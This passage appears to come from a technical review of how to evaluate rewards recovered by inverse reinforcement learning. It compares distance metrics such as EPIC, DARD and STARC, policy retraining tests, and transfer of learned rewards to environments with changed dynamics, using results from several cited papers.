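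Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, compare this to scoring a home robot that teleports across a room. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to restrict the averages to states the agent can reach:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γ R(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γ R(S′,A,S″)]

A is a random action, S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The rest of the calculation and the invariances are the same as in EPIC. The last term can still pair states that do not follow each other, although they are close together.

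Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target. These distances use transitions from random actions:

| Environment and reward | DARD | EPIC | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls: shaped true reward, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
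| Bouncing Balls: learned from reward labels | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls: learned from comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher: shaped true reward, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Reacher: learned from reward labels | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher: learned from comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, the reward learned from comparisons is closer to the true reward by EPIC distance, although it trained a much worse policy. DARD ranks the rewards correctly, but its distances can't be compared across tasks. A reward at a DARD distance of 0.110 from the true one trained a good policy in Bouncing Balls, while a reward at 0.064 trained a bad one in Reacher.

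DARD measures each reward against those of nearby transitions, so when these are all nearly equal, mostly noise remains. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in a maze with a smooth reward, and they warn that it will happen in robot tasks with short time steps and rewards such as the negative distance to a goal. DARD also depends on an accurate model of the dynamics, and its results apply only while those dynamics stay the same.

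None of the networks in these experiments learned from demonstrations, and learning from demonstrations makes the problem of unfamiliar inputs worse. DARD averages over a dense grid of possible actions in each state. If the energy were learned from demonstrations, DARD would mostly average extrapolated values, as EnergyFlow's baseline does, even on transitions that are physically possible.

### STARC: a distance tied to regret

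Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, aim to ignore every difference that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, namely shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. EPIC and DARD do not remove S′-redistribution, the shifting of reward between an action's possible outcomes. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics remove all of these differences, in three steps. One version works as follows:

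1. Choose a fixed policy π, such as acting uniformly at random, and compute its value V(s) in every state under the reward in question.
2. Replace the reward of each action with E[R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′)] − V(s), which is the action's ordinary advantage over π, and divide all the results by their overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

In the two-state environment, this turns every reward that explains the expert into the same one before scaling, which gives 0.69 for staying and −0.69 for switching in both states. For the two streets, the advantages are half a minute for the faster lane and minus half a minute for the slower, and the recovered reward has them exactly reversed.

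| Measure | Two-state environment: true reward and a shaped version | Two streets: true reward and a version with the lanes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| EPIC distance | 0 | 0.11 |
| DARD distance | 0 | 1 |
| STARC distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

EPIC's low value in the last column comes from the term γ m(s′), the average reward on the next street. With γ = 0.9, this term differs by 9 between the streets, while the choice of lane makes a difference of only 1. That difference between streets would matter if the cab could choose its next street, but here it hides the error. If the long street took 200 minutes instead of 20, the EPIC distance would fall to 0.006 and the cab would still take the wrong lane every time. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, under any dynamics, no fixed multiple of the EPIC distance limits regret as a share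 of the range of possible returns. This is compatible with Gleave and colleagues' bound, which grows with the size of the rewards, not with how much choices can change the return.

STARC metrics do have such a limit. If one policy scores higher than another under the recovered reward, switching to it loses at most a constant times the distance, where the loss is measured in true return as a share of its range. The worst such loss also has a lower bound proportional to the distance, so a large distance means that at least one of these switches would lose a large share of that range. Any other distance with both properties differs from STARC metrics only by bounded factors. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

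To test this, Skalse and colleagues generated small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. One choice of measures lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052.

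The method did less well with continuous states. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues used samples to estimate the distance between the true reward and four others, on a scale from 0 to 2. They got 0.90 for a shaped version, 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. The order is right, but the first distance should be 0 and the last 2. They attribute the inflated values to sampling noise, which always adds to a distance. A researcher who got 0.9 for a recovered reward could not tell from that number alone whether the reward was faithful.

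Intermediate values need careful interpretation even without noise. Skalse and Abate measured the effects of misspecification with a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1, and they say almost all pairs of rewards have a distance near 0.5. With distances based on squares, however, two unrelated rewards should be about 0.71 apart. The random reward in Reacher fits this, at 0.69 on the same scale.

### Distances from 2025 and 2026

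Critics have also objected to the amount of computation STARC requires. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, argue that comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid computationally intensive policy learning, and that computing values for a policy can take comparable effort. Skalse and colleagues consider their metrics easy to compute, since the values are for a fixed policy and can be estimated from samples.

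Nyanhongo and colleagues are mainly concerned with data that contain only a few of the possible transitions. A 10×10 gridworld has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. EPIC's sampling formula adds up the available rewards but divides by the number there would be if no transitions were missing, so gaps in the data distort the averages. The researchers demonstrated this with eight states and a constant reward altered by random shaping, for which the canonical form should always be zero. It was zero when all transitions were present, but its standard deviation across trials was 2.84 with 33% of transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

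The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), from Nyanhongo and colleagues, averages rewards over states that follow one another in the data. This alone would leave some of the shaping in place, so SRRD adds four more average rewards whose potentials cancel the rest. The theory assumes that the data are missing few of the transitions the environment's dynamics allow. Nyanhongo and colleagues report that SRRD outperformed EPIC and DARD when data were sparse, including when they corrected the faulty averages in all three methods. In one application, they used IRL to recover rewards from the behaviour of different agents, then identified the agents by comparing these rewards. Under SRRD, rewards from the same agent were more similar than rewards from different agents. This shows that the recovered rewards contain information about which agent they came from, but a plain record of each agent's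 habits would too.

In other recent work, the choice of measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) compares several measures and shows that each can assign zero distance to rewards that differ. One is based only on the best policies, so it cannot distinguish a reward from a multiple of it, and another ignores any reward the agent cannot collect. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a score called TAC, which measures how closely a recovered reward's ranking of trajectories matches the true reward's ranking. The paper uses TAC rather than training policies because training is resource-intensive in its environments and because a trained policy tests only which behaviour the reward ranks highest.

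### When there is no true reward

All of these distances need a second reward to compare with. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for data sets that include true rewards. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with a true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. Someone who had the true reward for a practical task could train on it directly instead of recovering one.

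Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The first is to learn a stand-in for the true reward from a large amount of human data and compare other rewards with that. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.10 of the true reward, any reward within 0.05 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward. But establishing that the stand-in is that close still requires some access to the true reward. The second is to compare rewards that different methods have recovered for the same task and put more trust in those that agree. This works only if the methods make different mistakes. EBIL and NEAR both reward closeness to the density of the expert's data, so their rewards could agree and both overvalue the door where the expert waits.

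A method's benchmark results are also limited evidence of how well it will work on new tasks, because benchmark experts often suit the method unusually well. For their tests on Swimmer, Hopper and a walking robot, Chen and colleagues generated demonstrations from policies trained with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. These policies come close to being softly optimal, as the method assumes, but people who demonstrate a task may not.

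## Training a new policy on the recovered reward

The most direct test of whether a recovered reward is usable is to train a new policy on it. However, the policy's score also depends on the training algorithm and on what happens when an episode ends, so a good or bad score is not necessarily due to the reward.

### How the test works

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, run the test in four steps:

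1. Learn a reward and freeze it.
2. Create a new policy with random initial weights.
3. Train this policy on the frozen reward, without access to the true reward.
4. Measure the trained policy's return under the true reward.

They call the new policy the relearner and the policy trained alongside the reward the sampler. A sampler can behave well even if its final reward cannot train another policy to do so. In that case, they argue, the method has learned a policy, and the reward was only an aid during training.

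EBIL freezes its energy before training any policy, so its ordinary benchmark score already measures how well a new policy does when trained on the recovered reward. GAIL and AIRL are usually scored on the policy trained alongside the reward. A new policy trained on their frozen rewards may do much worse, as happened with AIRL in Gleave and colleagues' maze.

A low true return can mean that the reward favours bad behaviour or that the algorithm failed to find the behaviour it favours. Comparing the learner's total with the expert's under the recovered reward, including any entropy bonus, helps to separate the two:

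| Learner's total under the recovered reward | True return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Below the expert's | Low | The training algorithm failed |
| At or above the expert's | Low | The reward favours bad behaviour |
| Below the expert's | High | The learner found good behaviour that the reward undervalues |
| At or above the expert's | High | The reward is usable with this algorithm and this amount of training |

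The learner that always waits at the door belongs in the second row because its total is higher than the expert's. Even a result in the last row does not show that the reward is faithful, since Michaud and colleagues' gridworld agents did well on a reward network that had learned the wrong rule. In small environments, one can compute the best policy exactly, as McKinney and colleagues did, to rule out a failure of the algorithm.

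### EBIL with four demonstrations

Liu and colleagues tested EBIL on simulated control tasks in two experiments, each with four demonstrated trajectories per task. The first used sub-optimal experts. The table gives average true returns at the end of training. GMMIL is an older method that rewards the learner for reducing a statistical distance between its data and the expert's.

| Method | Humanoid | Hopper | Walker2d | Swimmer | Inverted double pendulum |
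|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 100 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Behavioural cloning | 179 | 28 | 312 | 6 | 139 |
| GAIL | 300 | 1,673 | 329 | 24 | 327 |
| AIRL | 287 | 127 | 216 | −13 | 77 |
| GMMIL | 417 | 1,001 | 1,586 | −1 | 4,245 |
| RED | 140 | 641 | 641 | −4 | 6,400 |
| EBIL | 472 | 1,041 | 2,335 | 58 | 8,988 |
| Expert | 1,515 | 1,407 | 2,637 | 122 | 6,129 |

EBIL came first on every task except Hopper, although its Humanoid score was less than a third of the expert's. The second experiment used much better experts and added FAIRL, a variant of AIRL:

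| Method | LunarLander | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −233 | 14 | 0 |
| GAIL | −86 | 3,118 | 4,093 |
| AIRL | −66 | 3,399 | 3,987 |
| FAIRL | −117 | 3,354 | 4,226 |
| EBIL | 238 | 2,402 | 3,027 |
| Expert | 255 | 3,286 | 4,807 |

EBIL nearly matched the expert at landing a spacecraft, where the adversarial methods failed, but it scored about a quarter lower than those methods on the two walking robots. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to inaccuracy in the learned energy. They used a simple network without regularisation, and score matching uses only the recorded data, whereas an adversarial method keeps refining its model of the expert while the policy trains.

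Besides using experts of different quality, the two experiments report different policies. The first reports the policy at the end of training, and the second reports the best checkpoint. Reporting the best checkpoint helps methods that learn well and then deteriorate, as Liu and colleagues saw GAIL and AIRL do on the pendulum in the first experiment. On Walker2d, GAIL reached 12% of the expert's return in the first experiment and 85% in the second. Part of EBIL's lead in the first table therefore probably comes from the stability of training on a fixed reward. Stability is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the reward is closer to the expert's objective.

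### When a less accurate energy teaches better

On Hopper and Walker2d, with sub-optimal demonstrations, Liu and colleagues found that policies trained on half-trained energy networks could do better than those trained on well-trained ones. This casts some doubt on inaccurate energies as the cause of the gap on these two robots, because more training should then help. In the first experiment, the researchers trained the energy for 500 epochs on Walker2d and the pendulum, 1,900 on Swimmer, 3,000 on Humanoid and 6,000 on Hopper, while in the second they used 75,000 epochs throughout. EBIL's largest leads thus came from the energies with the least training, although the networks and the data also differed between the experiments.

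The cab speeds show how this can happen. The exact energy is 0 at 30 mph, 2 at 34, 50 at 50 and 112.5 at 60. EBIL's network ends with a tanh function, which squeezes these values into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose that a half-trained network has the right shape but makes every energy 50 times too small before this last step:

| Comparison | Energy difference, accurate network | Energy difference, half-trained network |
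|---|---|---|
| 34 mph against 30 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 60 mph against 50 | Almost 0 | 0.22 |

The accurate network distinguishes good driving from slightly fast driving, but it doesn't reward an untrained policy driving at 60 mph for slowing down. The half-trained network does reward that policy for slowing down, but it doesn't distinguish good driving from slightly fast driving. Which network produces the better policy depends on where the policy starts and how well it explores.

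An energy can therefore be a usable reward without being accurate, and a high return from a policy trained on a half-trained energy is not evidence that the energy describes the expert's behaviour precisely. On a task without a known reward, it is also unclear when to stop training the energy, because the loss is a poor guide and the comparison of expert with random trajectories is too easy to pass.

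### Rewards for staying alive

Many simulated robot tasks end as soon as the robot falls over, so even a constant positive reward teaches the learner to stay upright.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed this with GAIL in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. A common form of GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. They froze an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 everywhere, so the learner received 0.69 at every step whatever it did. Without using any demonstrations, the resulting policy reached a true return of around 1,000 on Hopper, which was about a third of the expert's return and higher than that of behavioural cloning.

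The figure of 1,000 is about what a robot earns under the task's own reward by standing still for a full episode. According to the documentation of Gym, the software library that includes Hopper, the reward at each step is a bonus for being alive, plus a reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for large actions. The default bonus is 1 in Gymnasium, the library's successor, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

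EBIL's score of 1,041 with sub-optimal experts is close to the 1,000 that a robot would earn by standing still for a full episode. In that experiment, Liu and colleagues converted the energy into the reward (1 − E)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and multiplied it by 5 for Hopper, so the reward was never negative. If the robot stayed up for all 1,000 steps, only about 0.04 points of its score per step came from moving forward, compared with about 0.41 for an expert that also stayed up throughout. The robot most likely learned mainly to stand, but the score alone doesn't establish this. A robot that earned 1 per step for staying alive and 1.6 per step for hopping forward, then fell after 400 steps, would also total 1,040. EBIL's standard deviation of only 0.53 fits a standing robot, but RED's policies had a similarly small spread around 641. Episode lengths would show whether the robot stayed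 up or fell early.

The same incentive could explain EBIL's best result, a score of 8,988 on the inverted double pendulum against 6,129 for the expert it was imitating. In that task, the learner balances two linked poles on a cart and the episode ends when they fall, so rewarding survival is almost the same as rewarding success at the task.

Survival cannot explain all the scores in the two tables. Walker2d has the same bonus of 1 per step, so most of EBIL's 2,335 must come from walking, and its Hopper score of 2,402 in the second experiment also requires forward movement. In Swimmer, the agent cannot fall and every episode has the same length, so a policy can learn nothing from a constant reward. EBIL's score of 58 there is less than half the expert's return but more than twice the next best score. This is the clearest evidence in the first table that the energy contains usable information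 about the task. In LunarLander, coming to rest ends the episode, so a positive reward at every step favours hovering over landing, yet EBIL nearly matched the expert.

A positive reward can do harm when the expert finishes quickly, because a learner can earn more by delaying. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, while a learner returns once from the second state to the first before finishing. For that learner, the best discriminator gives rewards of 0.69 for the first move, 0 for going back and 1.10 for the move to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path totals 1.78 and the path with the loop totals 2.44. The researchers saw the same problem when a simulated arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The arm failed completely when trained with the positive reward and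 600 human demonstrations.

Rewards that are always negative instead encourage the learner to end the episode early. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it tends to be negative at first because the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's early behaviour from the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the absorbing state after an episode ends, rather than setting it to zero. They add an indicator for this state to the discriminator's input, so it can learn whether the expert's episodes end there. With this change, the arm learned both tasks from the human demonstrations. The seals suite of test environments for reward and imitation learning instead removes information such as episode boundaries from standard tasks, so that a learner cannot exploit it.

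### NEAR on humanoid movements

Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with adversarial motion priors (AMP) on six movements, with five training runs per method. There is no true reward for walking like a particular person, so they measured how closely the learner's motion resembled the recordings. Pose error is the average distance between the learner's body parts and the expert's, after aligning the two movements in time. Spectral arc length measures smoothness, and values closer to the expert's are better.

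| Movement | Recorded clips | Pose error: NEAR | Pose error: AMP | Smoothness: NEAR | Smoothness: AMP | Smoothness: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −7.52 | −8.78 | −5.40 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.24 | −9.71 | −3.79 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 | −6.87 | −9.93 | −1.73 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | −6.60 | −8.10 | −12.28 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −4.72 | −13.84 | −4.71 |
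| Spin-kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −5.59 | −3.16 | −3.39 |

NEAR and AMP have similar pose errors with many clips, but NEAR's are clearly larger with a single clip. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to NEAR having to model the distribution of the expert's movements, which is hard with so little data, while AMP's discriminator only has to tell the expert from the learner. Chen and colleagues also found that Loop-Free IRL's results got worse when they cut the demonstrations to a half and then a quarter. However, the movements differ in more than the number of clips, and NEAR was closer than AMP to the expert's smoothness on four of the six, including the mummy walk.

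NEAR's policies learned from a frozen energy network, while AMP's learned alongside their discriminator. The comparison therefore shows that policies can learn complex movements from a fixed energy about as well as from an adversarial method if there are enough recordings. It cannot show whether the energy reflects what the performer was trying to do, because the score measures only how closely the policy's movements resemble the recorded ones.

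A reward other than the energy can also guide part of the new policy's training. In a version with a fixed noise width, Diwan and colleagues added a task reward for moving forward and for longer episodes, and the pose error fell from 0.49 to 0.42 for walking and from 0.62 to 0.57 for running. For the crane pose, the added reward was for episode length only, and the error fell from 1.38 to 1.23. These changes are smaller than the spread between runs, and in all three cases the smoothness moved further from the expert's. A retraining test that adds a task reward should therefore also report how a policy trained on that reward alone performs.

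### EnergyFlow on manipulation tasks

*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* includes such a comparison. The researchers trained policies for 200,000 steps with soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, on two simulated tasks. In Square, a robot fits a square nut onto a peg. In Transport, two arms work together to move a hammer from a closed container to a bin.

| Reward | Result on both tasks |
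|---|---|
| Sparse task reward, given only for success | Slow and noisy early learning |
| Raw energy | Early progress, then a plateau |
| Centred energy | Close to the hand-made dense reward |
| Centred energy plus sparse task reward | Best overall |

The hand-made dense reward uses knowledge of the task to guide the learner at each step. On Square, the policy trained on centred energy succeeded 95.3% of the time, the same rate as EnergyFlow's own cloned policy, so the reward preserved enough information to train a new policy on the task.

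The unknown offset in each state, which centring removes, is a more likely cause of the plateau than the one the paper gives. The paper attributes the plateau to raw energy rewarding the learner for staying in common states, but EnergyFlow's energy, unlike EBIL's, does not measure how common a state is.

Adding the sparse reward may help partly because of how episodes end. The training algorithm stops counting future rewards once the robot succeeds. Good actions have a positive centred reward, so a robot that finishes early misses the reward it could have collected by continuing, and a reward for success offsets this loss. The incentive to delay cannot have been very strong, because the centred energy did well without the sparse reward.

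More blur did not help here, unlike the blur from EBIL's half-trained networks. Evaluating the energy at a noise width of about 0.02 instead of 0.01 lowered the success rate on Square from 95.3% to 78.4%, and a width of 0.32 lowered it to 72.6%. Square requires fitting a nut onto a peg precisely, so fine distinctions near the expert's actions probably matter more than guidance far from them.

The paper also reports that EBIL succeeded on only 58.2% of Square trials. This figure is weak evidence about Liu and colleagues' method, because the paper used an adversarial implementation of EBIL, which updated the energy against samples from the learner.

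### Controls and over-optimisation

A constant reward is the easiest control to run, and Kostrikov and colleagues' result on Hopper shows why it is necessary. A random reward from an untrained network is a useful second control because it also tests the effect of the reward's form. If EBIL's energy network starts with outputs near zero, its reward for Hopper is about 2.5 per step before any training on demonstrations. Only improvement over such a baseline is evidence that the learner gained something from the demonstrations. EnergyFlow's test included no constant or random reward, although its sparse reward shows how hard the tasks are without guidance.

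The new policy also needs to be trained from scratch. McKinney and colleagues showed this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using rewards learned from comparisons between trajectories. They varied how long the sampler trained during reward learning, up to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training improved the sampler but made the new policies worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the compared trajectories were good, and the researchers suspect that the reward network therefore learned little about how an untrained policy could improve. Demonstrations usually contain no poor behaviour at all, so energy methods may be at least as vulnerable. Rewards learned from demonstrations can still pass the test, since McKinney and colleagues cite an IRL method by Ni and others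 whose rewards trained new policies to match the expert.

A sound test repeats the reward learning as well as the policy training, because some learned rewards succeed where others fail. In a small two-room environment where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room, some relearners did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues had computed these policies exactly, so the differences came from the rewards and not from the training algorithm. The samplers had rarely visited the outer room, and the reward networks sometimes gave it higher rewards than anything in the data. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, these wrongly high rewards shrank and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

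Training with several algorithms helps show whether the reward caused a failure. Liu and colleagues note that EBIL's rewards may require an algorithm that explores well, so a weak algorithm could fail even with a good reward. A weak algorithm could also hide a flaw in the reward, because it may never find the behaviour that the reward overvalues. McKinney and colleagues describe earlier work by Pan and others in which more capable agents sometimes earned more of a hand-written reward with known flaws and less of the true reward.

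Training for longer can expose the same flaws. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests rewards that its method had corrected using human preferences. New policies with different random seeds could learn from these rewards. Training for more steps improved the result in a simulation of pandemic policy, but in a simulation of blood glucose control, performance deteriorated when training lasted substantially longer than it had during reward learning. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during reward learning. This is sensible for getting a good policy, but a test of the reward should continue past that point and track both the recovered return and the true return. If the recovered return keeps rising while the true return falls, the learner is exploiting errors in the reward. EnergyFlow's test stopped at 200,000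 steps, so it is not known whether its centred energy would withstand longer training.

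## Whether recovered rewards transfer to new environments

If two rewards favour the same behaviour in the expert's environment, training policies there cannot show which is closer to the true reward. Even the log-probabilities of the expert's actions pass this test perfectly, although they contain nothing about why the expert acts as it does. In a stricter transfer test, the researcher changes what the actions lead to, trains a new policy on the frozen reward, and scores that policy on the true reward. No demonstration covers the new consequences, so the learner must rely on the reward alone.

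In the two-state environment, suppose we reverse the effects of the two actions in state A only, so that "stay" now leads to B and "switch" leads back to A. Before the change, the expert chose "stay" with probability 0.80 in both states under either reward. The reward with v = 0 in both states still gives 0.80. The exponentials of its values are 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to 1 in each state, so the soft values stay at zero wherever the actions lead. Under the reward with v = 1 in B, the soft value of B is now 0.39 higher than that of A, and the probability of "stay" becomes 0.93 in A and 0.70 in B. With v = 10 in B, the learner chooses "stay" in B only 3% of the time. The rewards now produce different behavior, and we cannot tell from the original demonstrations which one is right.

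### How the old dynamics get into a reward

A soft advantage depends on the old dynamics because it includes the value of the next state. At the junction where the motorway takes 20 minutes in total and the local road takes 22, the soft advantages are −0.13 for the motorway and −2.13 for the local road, assuming neither road has further junctions. If roadworks close the usual exit and send motorway traffic on a ten-minute diversion, a soft-optimal driver with a reward of minus the minutes spent would take the motorway about once in 3,000 trips. A learner trained on the old soft advantages would still take it 88% of the time. The diversion does not reduce this learner's reward, because a driver with only one possible action has a soft advantage of log 1 = 0.

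An energy fitted to the density of the expert's data has the same problem with actions and an additional one with states. The expert in the earlier example waited at a door for six steps to let other people through. If the corridor is empty in the new environment, there is no reason to wait, but the log-density of the door is still −0.51, compared with −2.30 for every other state. The energy therefore rewards a delay that the old environment caused, as if the expert had valued it. It also gives little guidance in places the expert never visited. If the usual bridge closes, the learner has to choose between detours, and an exact density would be close to zero on all of them.

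NEAR's energy depends on the old dynamics differently because its input is pairs of consecutive states, without actions. If a robot gets weaker motors but can still make the recorded movements, the energy still rewards them, and the learner only has to find new motor commands. If the robot loses a leg, it can no longer make the recorded movements, and the energy contains no information about the goal of those movements.

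Potential shaping does not by itself prevent transfer. Fu and colleagues give the example of a reward over states and actions,

r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s)

where T(s,a) is the next state in the training environment. Once the dynamics change, the learner arrives somewhere other than T(s,a), and the shaping terms no longer cancel along its path. They would still cancel if the program computed the shaping from the state that actually follows. In the two-state environment, this would bring the probability of "stay" back to 0.80 in both states for every choice of v.

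### AIRL's state-only reward

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. AIRL is meant to produce such a reward by splitting what it learns into a state-only reward g(s) and a shaping term. The shaping term absorbs the part that comes from the training environment's dynamics, so the researcher discards it after training and uses only g in the new environment.

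The theorem behind this assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. Suppose a recovered state-only reward explains the expert's policy and differs from the true one by φ(s). Since both rewards give the same policy, they differ by shaping, so for some function F of the state,

φ(s) = γ E[F(s′)] − F(s)

for every action. The left side does not depend on the action, so the average of F after each action must be the same. With deterministic dynamics, this means that F has the same value in every state the agent can reach from s in one step. If chains of states with a common predecessor link all the states, F is constant everywhere, and so is φ. A constant does not change which policies are best as long as every episode has the same length, so the recovered reward works under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues call the requirement on links the decomposability condition.

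They also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is true of rewards that take the state and action as inputs, but not of rewards that also take the next state, because the true reward plus potential shaping is then disentangled but depends on more than the current state. Restricting the reward to states is therefore not the only possible way to make it transferable.

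### The altered maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested the idea in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead. When they drew new random dynamics, policies trained on the state-only reward were optimal, while those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than random choice.

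They then ran two larger experiments. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It has to pass a wall on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run forward, and for the test the researchers disable and shrink its two front legs. The table gives true returns averaged over five runs. GAN-GCL is Finn and colleagues' adversarial form of guided cost learning, which uses a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories.

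| What the researchers carried over | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The two versions of AIRL provide the most informative comparison because they differ only in what the reward may depend on. In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one, while the state-action reward encouraged the learner to follow the old path into the wall. With the ant, the state-only reward produced forward movement and the state-action reward did not. The intact ant had run sideways, whereas the disabled one learned to turn towards its destination and crawl with its hind legs. No demonstration contained this gait,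 so the reward must have captured something about moving forward that did not depend on how the expert moved. The policy trained on this reward still earned less than half the return of one trained on the true reward.

For GAIL, Fu and colleagues transferred the policy rather than a reward. The policy had been close to optimal on the intact ant, and they did not let it adapt. GAN-GCL's failure is hard to attribute to transfer, because the method also did badly in unaltered environments. On an ordinary ant it scored 461, compared with 1,239 for AIRL and 1,538 for the expert.

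Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance in the original environment. On the simulated half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward, slightly more than the expert, but only 892 with a state-only one. On the ordinary ant the difference was smaller, 1,239 against 1,089. The state-only form doesn't guarantee a usable reward either, as AIRL's poor result in Gleave and colleagues' unaltered maze showed.

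An early follow-up, *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also tests learned rewards in environments that differ from the training ones. It uses empowerment, roughly how much an agent's actions influence its future states, to keep the policy from overfitting to the demonstrations. An agent can seek empowerment without demonstrations, so the transfer test should include a policy trained on empowerment alone for comparison.

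### How different the training environments must be

AIRL narrows the set of possible rewards by assumption. The alternative is to observe experts with the same goal under different dynamics. The identifiability results show that two such experts are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves both experts' policies optimal, but they assume perfect knowledge of both policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the case of finitely many demonstrations. They call a recovered reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, the optimal policy for the recovered reward achieves a true return, including the entropy bonus, within ε of the maximum.

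They give an example in which the identifiability condition holds but the recovered reward is the exact opposite of the true one. A good state is worth 1 per step and a bad state is worth 0. In one environment, the agent's actions have no effect, and the next state is bad with probability 0.75. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it to 0.25 + β. The expert's choices reveal its preference only through that action, and only weakly if β is small. With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the expert avoids the action 51.1% of the time, while an expert who wanted the bad state would avoid it 48.9% of the time. It would take several thousand recorded choices to tell the two experts apart reliably.

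The mistake can cause a large loss in a new environment. Suppose the agent can now choose, in the bad state, either to stay or to move permanently to the good state. A policy trained on the true reward leaves with probability 0.79 at each step, compared with 0.04 for a policy trained on the reversed reward. The average loss over the two starting states is 4.81, out of a best possible return of 16.2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report this loss, but their printed formula puts the choice in the good state instead, which would make the loss only about 1.1.

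Instead of a yes-or-no condition, they use principal angles to measure how different two environments are. The reward changes that don't affect the expert's behavior in an environment form a flat subspace of the space of all rewards. If the subspaces of two environments are nearly parallel, a change that has no effect on behavior in one has little effect in the other, so small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward. With two states, and leaving constants aside, each subspace is a line. The lines in the example are only about 2° apart for β = 0.05, and 36° apart for β = 0.75, the largest possible value. For the stay-or-switch environment and its version with the actions reversed in A, the angle is 56°, so demonstrations from both versions would easily separate the two rewards. After the reversal, the expert would choose "stay" in A 80% of the time under one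 reward and 93% under the other.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove two guarantees based on these angles. If at least two experts act under sufficiently different dynamics, a recovered reward that makes them all nearly optimal transfers to any dynamics. With a single expert, the guarantee covers only small changes to the dynamics. Energy methods such as EBIL and EnergyFlow learn from one expert in one environment, so at most the single-expert guarantee applies to them. That guarantee also requires the expert to be nearly optimal under the recovered reward, and the door example shows that a density energy can fail this requirement.

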